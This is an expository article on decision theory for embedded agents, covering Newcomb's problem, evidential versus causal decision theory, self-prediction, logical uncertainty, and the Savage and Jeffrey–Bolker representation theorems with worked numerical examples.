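# Decision theory for embedded agents: self-prediction and logical uncertainty

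## Why it matters to decision theory that the agent is part of the world

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Most versions of the theory place the agent outside the world it acts on. They use a list of acts, a set of possible states of the world, and an outcome for each pairing of an act with a state. An *embedded agent* is part of the world that it models and acts in. Every real agent is embedded, since brains and computers are physical things that obey the same laws as their surroundings.

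Treating the agent as separate from the world does little harm in everyday choices. A shopper comparing two kinds of coffee can safely ignore the fact that her deliberation is an event in her brain. Problems arise when other parts of the world depend on how she deliberates, as when someone has already predicted her choice. They also arise when she can predict, or even prove, what she will do before she decides, since her choice is itself a fact about the world.

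### Choice as maximization

The simplest formal picture of a choice is the operation that mathematicians write as arg max. It takes a function f, which gives every act a score, and returns the act with the highest score:

best act = arg max f(a), where a ranges over the available acts.

To use the formula, an agent needs to know f, which means knowing what each act would lead to, including the acts it won't perform. A chess program already has this information because the rules of chess determine which position follows each legal move, and the program is not itself a piece on the board.

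An agent inside the world is not given such a function. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates the problem with a deterministic program running in a deterministic environment. The program will perform exactly one act, so it is unclear which other acts it could have performed, or how to construct an imaginary world in which it performs one of them. Resolving this would require a theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if something false were true. Soares and Fallenstein judged that no satisfactory theory of counterfactuals existed.

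When an agent imagines acting differently, it has to decide how much of the rest of the world to hold fixed. The rest of the world includes the reasoning that led to the act, any copy of the agent's program running elsewhere, and any forecast made by studying that program. Much of the disagreement between the two main schools of decision theory is about whether these should change along with the act.

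### Dualistic and embedded agents

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of agent with two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pictures, and he can try an input and see what happens. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He may be unsure which game it is, but he knows which inputs produce which outputs in any given game, and he has no need to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so when she acts on it she "is the universe poking itself". She has no function from actions to outcomes, only an environment that includes her, and the act she will choose is one of the facts about that environment.

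Agents like Alexei are *dualistic*, a word that recalls the doctrine that mind and matter are separate substances. The standard example is AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) spells out the design's assumption that AIXI's policy, its rule for turning past experience into actions, stays fixed and that nothing in the environment can overwrite it.

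According to Demski and Garrabrant, four features distinguish an embedded agent: it has no well-defined input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about itself and improve itself, and it is made of parts much like those of the environment. These features are related. For instance, a world much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, and once there are copies, it is no longer clear where the agent's output ends. An agent made of ordinary parts can also overheat, break or be altered by someone else, so the environment can affect it other than through its senses.

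Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, drew a sharper consequence. They let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. Once the environment contains the code, they observe, there is for every agent some environment that always pays that agent 0 and always pays every other agent 1. No choice of act helps there. The payoff depends on which program does the choosing, and a function from acts to scores leaves that out. The example is contrived, but its starting point is not. As Orseau remarked in an interview, MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), any intelligent program that people write will be a part of the world, and the world will compute it. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation where Demski, Garrabrant, Soares and Fallenstein wrote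 the works above.)

### Probability and expected utility

Agents rarely know for certain what their acts will lead to, so decision theorists score acts by averages. This takes numbers for beliefs and numbers for values. On the side of belief, a probability between 0 and 1 measures how confident the agent is in a proposition, a claim that may be true or false. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, illustrates the idea with a die. The agent considers six possible worlds, one for each face, and a proposition is a set of them: "the die came up even" is the set {2, 4, 6}. The *conditional probability* of A given B is the probability of A on the assumption that B is true:

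P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than 0.

With a fair die the probability of a six is 1/6. Given that the throw was even, it is (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3.

In this scheme, a proposition can be about the agent itself. "I drink a glass of Chianti" is a set of possible worlds like any other. An agent's *act credence* for an act is the probability it gives to the proposition that it will perform that act.

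On the side of value, a *utility* is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The *expected utility* of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a student who wonders whether to study for an exam:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Study | utility 1, probability 0.9 | utility −8, probability 0.1 |
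| Don't study | utility 5, probability 0.2 | utility −2, probability 0.8 |

The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She might have argued instead that if she is going to pass, she is 4 points better off not studying, and if she is going to fail, she is 6 points better off not studying, so she shouldn't study either way. This is an argument from *dominance*, where one act dominates another if it is better in every state of the world. The argument fails here because it treats passing as settled, when studying raises her chance of passing from 0.2 to 0.9.

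### Evidential and causal decision theory

Dominance reasoning is reliable only if the states are independent of the acts. "Independent" can be read in two ways, and each reading corresponds to a different decision rule.

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule that picks the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being performed. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the possible states and U stands for utility, the score of an act A is

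P(S₁ | A) × U(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × U(A and S₂) + …

The student calculated this sum. The act with the highest sum is the one the agent would be most glad to learn it had performed.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule that picks the act whose expected causal consequences are best. There are several versions. In David Lewis's, the agent lists hypotheses K₁, K₂ and so on about how the things it cares about depend causally on its acts. Its present act has no influence on which of these is true, so each keeps the same probability whatever act the agent is considering:

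P(K₁) × U(A and K₁) + P(K₂) × U(A and K₂) + …

Studying is evidence of passing because it helps cause passing, so the student should study under either rule. The rules give different answers when an act is evidence of something it does not cause.

The standard case is *Newcomb's problem*, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or both boxes. It knows that a reliable predictor has already forecast its choice and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the forecast was that the agent would take that box alone.

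| | Forecast: opaque box alone | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent is 95% confident that the forecast is correct, whichever way it chooses, and values money in proportion to its amount. Under EDT, taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000, and taking both has 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so an agent that follows EDT takes one box. Under CDT, the agent's choice cannot affect what is in the opaque box. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box has an expected value of 1,000,000q and taking both has 1,000,000q + 1,000, so an agent that follows CDT takes both, whatever q is.

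Philosophers have argued over Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without agreeing. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the money is already in place, so a well-meaning friend who could see into the opaque box would advise taking both, whatever she saw. They say one-boxers end up rich because they were offered a better pair of boxes, and that taking one box no more made them rich than flying business class makes its passengers rich.

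EDT looks odd in some cases. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that one gene causes both cancer and the urge to smoke. For a person who believes this and enjoys smoking, smoking may still have the lower expected utility under EDT because it would be evidence that she has the gene, even though giving it up would not improve her health.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out a compromise on behalf of CDT. Before the forecast, a rational person should cultivate a disposition to take one box, since the predictor will reward it, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes to choose. This position may be stable for a human being, but it is harder to defend for a computer program, whose disposition and act both come from the same code.

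The *twin prisoner's dilemma* replaces the predictor with a second player. The two players are identical deterministic programs and know it, and each chooses, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. In the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. An agent that follows CDT assigns a fixed probability p to the other player cooperating. Its expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1. An agent that follows EDT takes its own choice as proof of the other's, so it compares 2 with 1 and cooperates. If it instead thinks that the two choices will match with probability m, whichever choice it makes, its expected payoff is 2m from cooperating and 3 − 2m from defecting,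 so it still cooperates whenever m is above 3/4.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) argued that the prisoners' dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player. He held that the predictor need only be some process outside the agent's influence that tends to match the agent's choice. The best such process is a replica, which may be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer, or another person in the same predicament. The replica need not be very reliable. With a thousand and a million dollars at stake, EDT and CDT disagree once the agent's average estimate of the replica's reliability exceeds 0.5005. Lewis thought it rational to defect however alike the players were.

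Soares and Fallenstein take the opposite view of the twins. They grant that a programmer who could alter one of the two programs after the copying and before the play should make it defect, but they hold that a programmer writing the program that will face its own copy should make it cooperate. CDT treats every choice like the first case, varying the agent's act while holding the twin's fixed. But identical deterministic programs with identical inputs cannot act differently. The link between them is logical, not causal, so a causal model leaves it out.

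Alexei never meets this difficulty because the game contains no copy of him, but for Emmy it is hard to rule out. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether one of two robots with the same code and the same experiences should act as though it controlled both, and they answer that this depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) reach the same issue from machine learning, by studying idealized agents that predict their own actions together with everything else they observe. Such agents come to treat their own actions as evidence about what similar agents will do, so they reason as EDT prescribes and can cooperate with a twin.

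This does not yet settle the choice in favour of EDT, because EDT and CDT each require something that an embedded agent may be unable to supply. EDT uses probabilities conditional on each act, and the ratio that defines them is 0/0 for an act that the agent is certain it will not perform. CDT needs a causal model in which the act is a single variable that the agent can imagine changing while its causes stay the same. An accurate model of a computer contains transistors rather than a single variable for the act, and some of what the transistors do, such as heating up during a long calculation, may also affect the outcome.

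### Two ways to naturalize decision theory

Philosophers worked on parts of this subject long before anyone spoke of embedded agents. Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) assigned probabilities to the agent's own acts, in what is now called the Jeffrey–Bolker framework. In 2012, Orseau and Ring published their formal model of an agent computed by its environment. Demski and Garrabrant first released *Embedded Agency* in 2018, followed it with a paper version in early 2019, and revised both substantially in 2020. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein, 2025) connects the two lines of work by proposing Jeffrey's theory as a starting point for embedded agency. It distinguishes a *framework*, which represents an agent's beliefs and values, from a *decision rule*, which picks an act given that representation. EDT and CDT are decision rules, and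 an agent can apply either within the Jeffrey–Bolker framework.

Herrmann's dissertation also distinguishes two things that "naturalizing" decision theory might mean. One project is to describe agents with limited computing power, whose reasoning has to be computable or get by on limited energy. The other is to describe an agent that sees itself as part of nature, which makes sense even for an ideal reasoner with no limits. Herrmann pursues the second project for ideal reasoners, to keep the puzzle about self-knowledge separate from the puzzle about limits. The agent only has to take the same attitudes of belief and desire towards propositions about itself as towards propositions about other things. It need not believe that the world is deterministic.

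An agent with limited computing power faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth is already fixed by logic or computation but which the agent has not worked out. The standard theory usually rules this out by assuming logical omniscience, meaning that the agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth. Seeing itself as part of nature also leads an agent to *self-prediction*, which means forming beliefs about its own present or future choices. This raises the question of how an agent can deliberate about a choice while assigning probabilities to what it will choose.

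An agent that knows its own program faces the problems of self-prediction and logical uncertainty together. The output of a deterministic program on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the millionth digit of pi. With unlimited computing power, the agent could derive that fact from its program and input, and so know its choice before making it. If its computing power is limited, it may not be able to finish the derivation before it finishes deciding, and until then it is uncertain about a mathematical fact, namely what it will choose.

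## Giving probabilities to one's own acts: from Savage to Jeffrey and Bolker

The example of the student deciding whether to study assumed a probability of passing for each act and a utility for each result. Decision theorists justify attributing such numbers to an agent by proving *representation theorems*. According to such a theorem, if the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, then there are probabilities and utilities on which the agent always prefers whatever has the higher expected utility. The theorems differ in what the preferences are about, and in the best-known one the agent's own acts have no probabilities.

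### Savage's framework

Leonard Savage published that theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and economists still rely on it. He works with three kinds of object. *States* describe whatever lies outside the agent's control and affects how things turn out. *Consequences* are the results that she cares about. *Acts* are functions from states to consequences, so an act and a state together determine exactly one consequence. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the example of someone who has an appointment and can walk or take the bus:

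| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | very late, with a fare to pay | early, with a fare to pay |
| Walk | slightly late, no fare | slightly late, no fare |

Each row is an act. The agent has beliefs about the columns and desires about the cells, and she chooses among the rows.

Savage supposes that she can rank acts. Write f ⪰ g if she likes act f at least as much as act g. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function P on the states, together with a utility function U on the consequences, such that

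f ⪰ g if and only if P(S₁) × U(f(S₁)) + P(S₂) × U(f(S₂)) + … ≥ P(S₁) × U(g(S₁)) + P(S₂) × U(g(S₂)) + …

The only freedom left in U is the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale.

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, explains how Savage uses an agent's preferences to test whether she thinks two events E and F equally likely. Savage takes two outcomes, one of which she prefers to the other, such as a prize and nothing. He asks her to compare getting the prize if E happens and nothing if F happens with getting the prize if F happens and nothing if E happens. If she is indifferent, she thinks E and F equally likely. One of Savage's axioms is that this test gives the same answer whichever two such outcomes he uses.

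The test works only if the agent can rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event. Savage therefore assumes that her ranking covers every function from states to consequences, which philosophers call the *Rectangular Field Assumption*. With ten states and ten consequences, she has to rank ten billion acts, and nobody could perform most of them. For example, if the states concern tomorrow's weather and the consequences include nuclear war and peace, she has to compare carrying an umbrella with an act that brings about nuclear war if it rains and peace if it doesn't.

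Even for ordinary acts, Savage's table is hard to draw up correctly. Bradley points out that each act must have a definite consequence in every state, the value of a consequence must not depend on the state or the act, and the probability of a state must not depend on the act. Buying health insurance can break the last two conditions, since a given income may be worth more to someone who is ill, and someone with insurance may take less care of her health. The agent can try to describe the problem differently, but coarse descriptions make it easier to give acts definite consequences, while fine ones are needed to make the value of those consequences independent of the state.

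### Richness and austerity

Herrmann proposes two requirements for modelling an agent that regards itself as part of nature. *Richness* requires the model to contain everything the agent reasons about, including the agent and its own reasoning. *Austerity* requires the model to contain only what the agent considers possible. Both depend on how the agent believes the world works, even if that belief is wrong. An agent that thinks angels may exist can have them in its model, but an agent that is certain there are none should not have to rank prospects that involve them.

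Savage's framework is not rich enough to include an agent's credences about her own acts, because it assigns probabilities only to sets of states, and an act is not a set of states. It also gives her no probabilities for which acts will be available, although learning that an act is available can tell her a great deal. The framework also assumes a lot, since its Rectangular Field Assumption requires her to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states.

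The act that makes war depend on rain shows how these two failures are connected. Jeffrey pointed out that an agent could take such an offer seriously only by revising her beliefs about the causes of war and weather, and these are among the beliefs that the procedure is meant to measure. The model must either leave out this revision, and with it some of her reasoning, or include possibilities that she rejects.

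### Propositions in place of states and acts

Jeffrey used one kind of object, the proposition, for everything an agent believes, wants or does. The distinction between states and consequences then becomes a matter of convenience. In Bradley's example, rain is a state of the world to a farmer and a consequence to a shaman who performs a rain dance. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will, though Jeffrey gave no account of how she identifies these propositions. "I take the bus" has a probability like any other proposition, and she can also ask how welcome the news of its truth would be.

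The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in the 1960s. His construction starts from a *Boolean algebra* of propositions, a collection that contains not-A whenever it contains A, and contains A ∧ B ("A and B") and A ∨ B ("A or B") whenever it contains A and B. It includes a proposition T, which is true in every world the agent considers possible, and a proposition F, which is true in none. Bolker also assumes that the algebra is *complete*, meaning roughly that it contains the disjunction of any set of its members, even an infinite one. Finally, he assumes that it is *atomless*, meaning that every proposition except F divides into smaller ones that are also possible.

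Broome illustrates atomlessness with "I have a refreshing swim with friends", which Savage had listed as a consequence. The swim may or may not cause cramp, and a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown. Each case can be divided further, without end, so no proposition is a final outcome whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs about what else might be true.

The agent ranks every proposition except F. Write A ≻ B if she would rather learn that A is true than that B is, and A ≈ B if she is indifferent. The ranking must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy a continuity condition that rules out sudden jumps when a sequence of propositions approaches a limit. It must also satisfy two further axioms, which are the most important.

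*Averaging* applies when A and B cannot both be true:

- if A ≻ B, then A ≻ (A ∨ B) ≻ B;
- if A ≈ B, then A ≈ (A ∨ B) ≈ B.

Learning that one of two things is true, without learning which, is at least as good as learning the worse one and at most as good as learning the better one.

*Impartiality* concerns propositions A and B that cannot both be true and that the agent likes equally. If (A ∨ C) ≈ (B ∨ C) for some C that is incompatible with both and that she does not like exactly as much as A and B, then (A ∨ D) ≈ (B ∨ D) for every D that is incompatible with both.

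Impartiality is easier to understand as a test of equal probability. Let A and B both have value 0, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3, and let C have value 10 and probability 0.2. Learning A ∨ C raises the probability of C to 0.2/0.3, so A ∨ C has a value of about 6.7. Learning B ∨ C raises it only to 0.2/0.5, so B ∨ C has a value of 4. The agent prefers A ∨ C because A is less likely than B, which makes C more probable given A ∨ C than given B ∨ C. She would be indifferent only if A and B were equally probable, and by Impartiality the test gives the same result whichever third proposition it uses.

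This explanation relies on expected utility, which the axioms are supposed to establish. Broome finds that unsatisfactory, but he notes that Savage's test for equal probability has the same defect. Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, his notes for a symposium in Jeffrey's honour, went further and called Impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Impartiality is still more austere than those gambles, because it compares only propositions in the agent's own algebra, at the probabilities they already have, so she never has to imagine that a coin toss determines the weather.

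### Bolker's existence theorem

By Bolker's existence theorem, if the algebra is complete and atomless and the ranking satisfies the axioms, then there are a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that, for all propositions A and B other than F,

A ⪰ B if and only if U(A) ≥ U(B), where U(A) = v(A) / P(A).

U(A) is the *desirability* of A, and v(A) is U(A) multiplied by the probability of A. The function v is a *signed measure*, which means that it is additive like a probability, so v(A ∨ B) = v(A) + v(B) when A and B are incompatible, but it can be negative.

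Suppose an agent gives probability 0.45 to swimming without cramp, which has desirability 10, and 0.05 to swimming with cramp, which has desirability −10. For the proposition that she swims, v is 0.45 × 10 + 0.05 × (−10) = 4 and P is 0.5, so its desirability is 4/0.5 = 8. This is the average of 10 and −10 with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the probabilities of avoiding and getting cramp given that she swims. The desirability of any proposition A is the sum that EDT uses to score an act, where S₁, S₂ and so on can be any list of propositions of which exactly one must be true. In *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, Joyce (2000) calls this freedom to choose the list partition invariance and holds that every reasonable theory of choice needs it. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only when the states settle everything the agent cares about, while Jeffrey's also works for the rough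 descriptions that people use in practice.

Since desirability is a conditional average, some natural inferences about preference turn out to be invalid. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* considers someone who would rather be dead tomorrow than be dishonoured today. It seems to follow that she would rather avoid dishonour than avoid death. But suppose that she means to kill herself if she is dishonoured, and that her attitudes are these:

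| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonoured and dead | 0.33 | 0 |
| Dead, not dishonoured | 0.33 | 1 |
| Dishonoured, still alive | 0.01 | −100 |
| Neither | 0.33 | 10 |

She prefers death, which has a desirability of 0.5, to dishonour, which has −2.9. Yet she also prefers not being dead (6.8) to not being dishonoured (5.5), because if she learns that she will be alive tomorrow, it is very likely that she has kept her honour too, whereas if she learns that she has kept her honour, there is still an even chance that she will be dead.

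Averaging also excludes propositions with probability zero from the ranking. If A ≻ B and B has probability 0, then A ∨ B has the same desirability as A, but Averaging requires A ∨ B to be strictly worse than A. Bolker defended this restriction by arguing that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events they think cannot occur.

### War, weather and a billion dollars

Savage's theory and its relatives include some form of *independence principle*. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version, an agent who prefers one prospect to another must still prefer it when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. An analogous principle for propositions would be that if A ≻ B, then (A ∨ C) ≻ (B ∨ C), provided that A, B and C are mutually exclusive. This principle can fail in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework.

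Herrmann shows this by adding a third possibility to an example of Jeffrey's. The possibilities are a thermonuclear war next week, fine weather next week, and the arrival of a package containing a billion Canadian dollars. Treat them as mutually exclusive, and suppose that the agent's attitudes are as follows:

| | Probability | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| War | 0.001 | −1,000 |
| Fine weather | 0.5 | 1 |
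| A billion dollars | 0.000001 | 100 |

She prefers the money to the fine weather. In Savage's framework, one act brings war if a fair coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails, and another brings war on heads and the money on tails. Their expected utilities are 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1 = −499.5 and 0.5 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 100 = −450, so she prefers the second act.

In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework there is no coin, and she compares two pieces of news:

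- U(war or fine weather) = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.5 × 1) / 0.501 ≈ −1
- U(war or a billion dollars) = (0.001 × (−1,000) + 0.000001 × 100) / 0.001001 ≈ −999

Now she much prefers the news about the weather. If either war or fine weather is coming, it is almost certainly fine weather, but if either war or a billion dollars is coming, it is almost certainly war. The independence principle holds in Savage's framework because the coin gives war the same probability in both acts, whatever the agent believes about wars and packages. In a disjunction, however, the propositions keep the relative probabilities she actually gives them. She can therefore violate independence without being confused, and as Broome remarks, the theory can do without one of the most criticized axioms in the subject.

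### Why preferences may not settle an act credence

Austerity has a price. Savage's theorem yields exactly one probability function, but Bolker's usually yields many. By Bolker's uniqueness theorem, if P and v represent an agent's preferences, then P′ and v′ represent the same preferences if and only if

v′ = av + bP and P′ = cv + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc > 0, cv(T) + d = 1, and cv(A) + dP(A) > 0 for every A in the ranking. The second condition makes the new probabilities add up to 1, and the third keeps them positive. The new desirabilities are

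U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d).

For example, let A be the proposition that an agent accepts a certain job. She gives A and not-A a probability of 0.5 each, their desirabilities are 1 and −1, and every other desirability lies between −1 and 1. Then v(A) = 0.5, v(not-A) = −0.5 and v(T) = 0. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1, the new probability of A is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, and its new desirability is 1/1.5 = 2/3.

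| | Original numbers | Transformed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Probability of not-A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Desirability of A | 1 | 2/3 |
| Desirability of not-A | −1 | −2 |
| Desirability of T | 0 | 0 |

U/(0.5U + 1) increases with U throughout the range from −1 to 1, so the ranking of propositions is the same. Someone who knew all of this agent's preferences could not tell whether she thought herself 50% or 75% likely to take the job. Her preferences fit any probability of A strictly between 0 and 1, because the new probability is 0.5 + 0.5c and c can be any number strictly between −1 and 1.

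The transformation multiplies the probability of a proposition by cU + d, a factor that depends only on the proposition's desirability. Two equally desirable propositions therefore keep the same ratio of probabilities, which is why the test behind Impartiality works. The ratios between act credences are especially likely to change, because an agent who cares about a choice seldom finds her acts equally desirable.

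Bolker and Jeffrey explained that the looseness arises because they use fewer preferences than Savage does. Savage can determine probabilities more tightly because he also uses the agent's rankings of gambles she believes to be impossible.

### Two ways to get a unique probability

One remedy is to assume that desirability has no upper or lower limit. Then cU + d can be positive for every proposition only if c = 0, and in that case P′ = P.

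Joyce thinks a rational agent could not have such preferences, because of the St. Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has infinite value because it offers ever larger prizes with ever smaller probabilities. But Broome, writing ten years earlier, points out that constructing this gamble requires assigning artificial probabilities to the prizes, which the Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not allow. Even so, he finds no intuitive account of what distinguishes preferences without limits. Having no best or worst proposition does not distinguish them, because some preferences with limits have none either. The assumption is therefore a weak basis for act credences, since it is hard to see why an agent's beliefs about what she will do should become definite only when her desires have no limit.

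The other remedy is to treat belief as basic alongside preference. Joyce gives the agent a second ranking, which orders propositions by how confident she is in them. This ranking must be complete and transitive, and if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she must be at least as confident in X as in Y exactly when she is at least as confident in X ∨ Z as in Y ∨ Z. If the ranking also meets a continuity condition, and likely propositions can always be divided into less likely ones, then by a theorem of Cesáreo Villegas exactly one probability function represents it. A further coherence principle requires the ranking to agree with any comparisons of confidence that her preferences settle. Herrmann mentions a similar proposal by Arif Ahmed, who takes judgements of equal confidence as basic.

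Savage and others in his tradition hoped to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational preference. Joyce gives up that hope and argues that this is no loss. If rational belief did depend on preference, he argues, a person with mild desires could not hold definite opinions about how likely very good things are compared with very bad ones. Yet even a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely. Joyce also calls the uniqueness that rival theories achieve mostly "smoke and mirrors", because it depends on implausibly large sets of prospects.

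Joyce's remedy is the more natural one for an embedded agent. An agent that studies its own source code or remembers what it did last time has evidence about what it will do, and this evidence can support a credence about its own act regardless of what the agent wants.

### Room for both EDT and CDT

Jeffrey's 1965 book recommended the act with the highest desirability, which is EDT. For this reason people often treat the framework and the rule as one thing. They come apart once the score of an act is written in a more general form, as Bradley does:

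V(A) = P_A(S₁) × U(A ∧ S₁) + P_A(S₂) × U(A ∧ S₂) + …

Here P_A(S) is the probability of S on the supposition that the agent performs A. If P_A(S) is the conditional probability P(S | A), the rule is EDT. Causal decision theorists define P_A(S) differently. In Lewis's version, the states are hypotheses K about what depends causally on the agent's acts, and P_A(K) is the unconditional probability P(K). Those hypotheses are propositions in the same algebra, so an agent can follow either rule without changing how it represents its beliefs and desires.

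Broome goes further and separates valuation from decision. In his example, a government is deciding whether to expand the money supply, and the public will probably predict its decision. Expansion leads to inflation if the public expects it and to higher employment if not. Holding back changes nothing if the public expects it and leads to a depression if not. Expansion has the better result whatever the public expects. But it would be better news to learn that the government will hold back, because the public will probably have predicted the decision, and no change is better than inflation. Broome thinks desirability correctly measures which option would be better, even if the government ought to expand. A defender of EDT would deny that a government should choose the option it would be sorrier to learn it had chosen. But both sides can accept desirability as a measure of how good a piece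 of news is.

An agent's preferences do not determine unique probabilities in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, and this is a greater problem for CDT than for EDT. Suppose that act A has desirability 1 under hypothesis K₁ and −1 under K₂, that not-A has desirability 0 under both, and that each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. Under Lewis's formula the two acts tie at 0. Bolker's transformation with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1 changes the probability of K₁ to 0.625 and the desirabilities of A under the two hypotheses to 2/3 and −2, so A scores 0.625 × 2/3 − 0.375 × 2 = −1/3. With c = −0.5 instead, A scores +1/3. Not-A stays at 0 both times. The agent's preferences among propositions are the same throughout, and the acts still tie under EDT, but CDT ranks not-A higher after the first transformation and A higher after the second. An agent that follows CDT therefore needs probabilities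 that its preferences do not determine.

*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* (Joyce 1999) provides for this. Its theorem starts from a confidence ranking and a preference ranking, both made under suppositions, so the agent can compare X on the supposition that C with Y on the supposition that D. If the rankings satisfy Joyce's axioms, they determine exactly one probability function for suppositions, and they determine desirability up to the choice of a zero and a unit. One more condition on the confidence ranking turns supposition into ordinary conditional probability, which gives EDT, and other conditions give versions of CDT. Joyce concludes that the two theories agree about what value is and disagree only about the standpoint from which an agent should assess its acts.

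Jeffrey came to defend EDT in another way, by questioning whether Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision. His argument in *Decision* depends on acts having probabilities. Let A be taking only the opaque box and B the million being inside. A full description of the predictor might include P(B | A) = 0.95, P(B | not-A) = 0.05 and also P(A | B) = 0.95. But these three numbers together determine the odds of A:

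P(A) / P(not-A) = (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.95) = 1.

The agent's act credence is therefore exactly 0.5 before any deliberation. Jeffrey argued that in an ordinary decision only the probabilities of states given acts stay fixed, while those of acts given states change as the agent makes up its mind. This is an objection to versions of Newcomb's problem that fix both sets of probabilities. A two-boxer can avoid it by specifying only P(B | A) and P(B | not-A), which are the only probabilities needed to calculate the expected values.

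### Objections to the framework

Herrmann and colleagues also made their case for the Jeffrey–Bolker framework in a post on an online forum, where readers raised several objections.

According to one reader, Savage's framework can also be rich if one stretches its terms. A "state" can be anything that, together with an act, determines a consequence, so it could include facts about the agent as well as the outside world. But if "I take the bus" is part of a state, walking must still have a consequence in that state, because Savage defines each act as a function on all the states. The stretched model therefore assigns credences to acts by including combinations of acts and states that the agent knows to be impossible. If one removes those combinations, the acts no longer include every function from states to consequences, and Savage's proof requires every such function.

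The same reader suggested that Jeffrey and Bolker ask more of the agent than Savage does, because she has to supply a structured algebra of propositions as well as a ranking. This is partly right, since no real agent divides every proposition without end, and a unique probability requires a second ranking. But Savage's set of acts is also a large structure, and Averaging is much weaker than independence. Joyce defends the structural axioms by arguing that a reasonable agent need only be able to extend her attitudes to a complete and atomless algebra, without already having done so.

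Another reader asked why one should bother with Bolker's theorem at all. One could take probability and desirability as basic and assume, for incompatible X and Y with P(X ∨ Y) above 0, that

U(X ∨ Y) = w × U(X) + (1 − w) × U(Y), where w = P(X | X ∨ Y).

This works for small finite algebras and keeps act credences, but it gives someone who doubts that rational agents have such numbers no argument that they do.

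Readers also questioned how much richness requires. One described an agent who wakes on seven days, each time with her memory erased, and has to guess which of two envelopes contains money. The money's location depends on her earlier choices. He argued that no probability for "the money is in envelope 1 today" would serve her well, because the sentence can be true on one day and false on another. Herrmann and colleagues replied that richness requires the model to include only the credences the agent does have, once "today" has a precise meaning. She need not have a credence in every sentence, and her credences need not be accurate. This reply answers the objection to richness but leaves open which credence she should have.

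A more technical objection is that probability zero does not mean impossibility. If a physical constant could be any real number in some range, each exact value might have probability 0, even though one of them is the true value. An atomless algebra avoids this example because it contains no proposition as specific as a single exact value, only propositions such as "the constant lies between these two numbers", which have positive probability.

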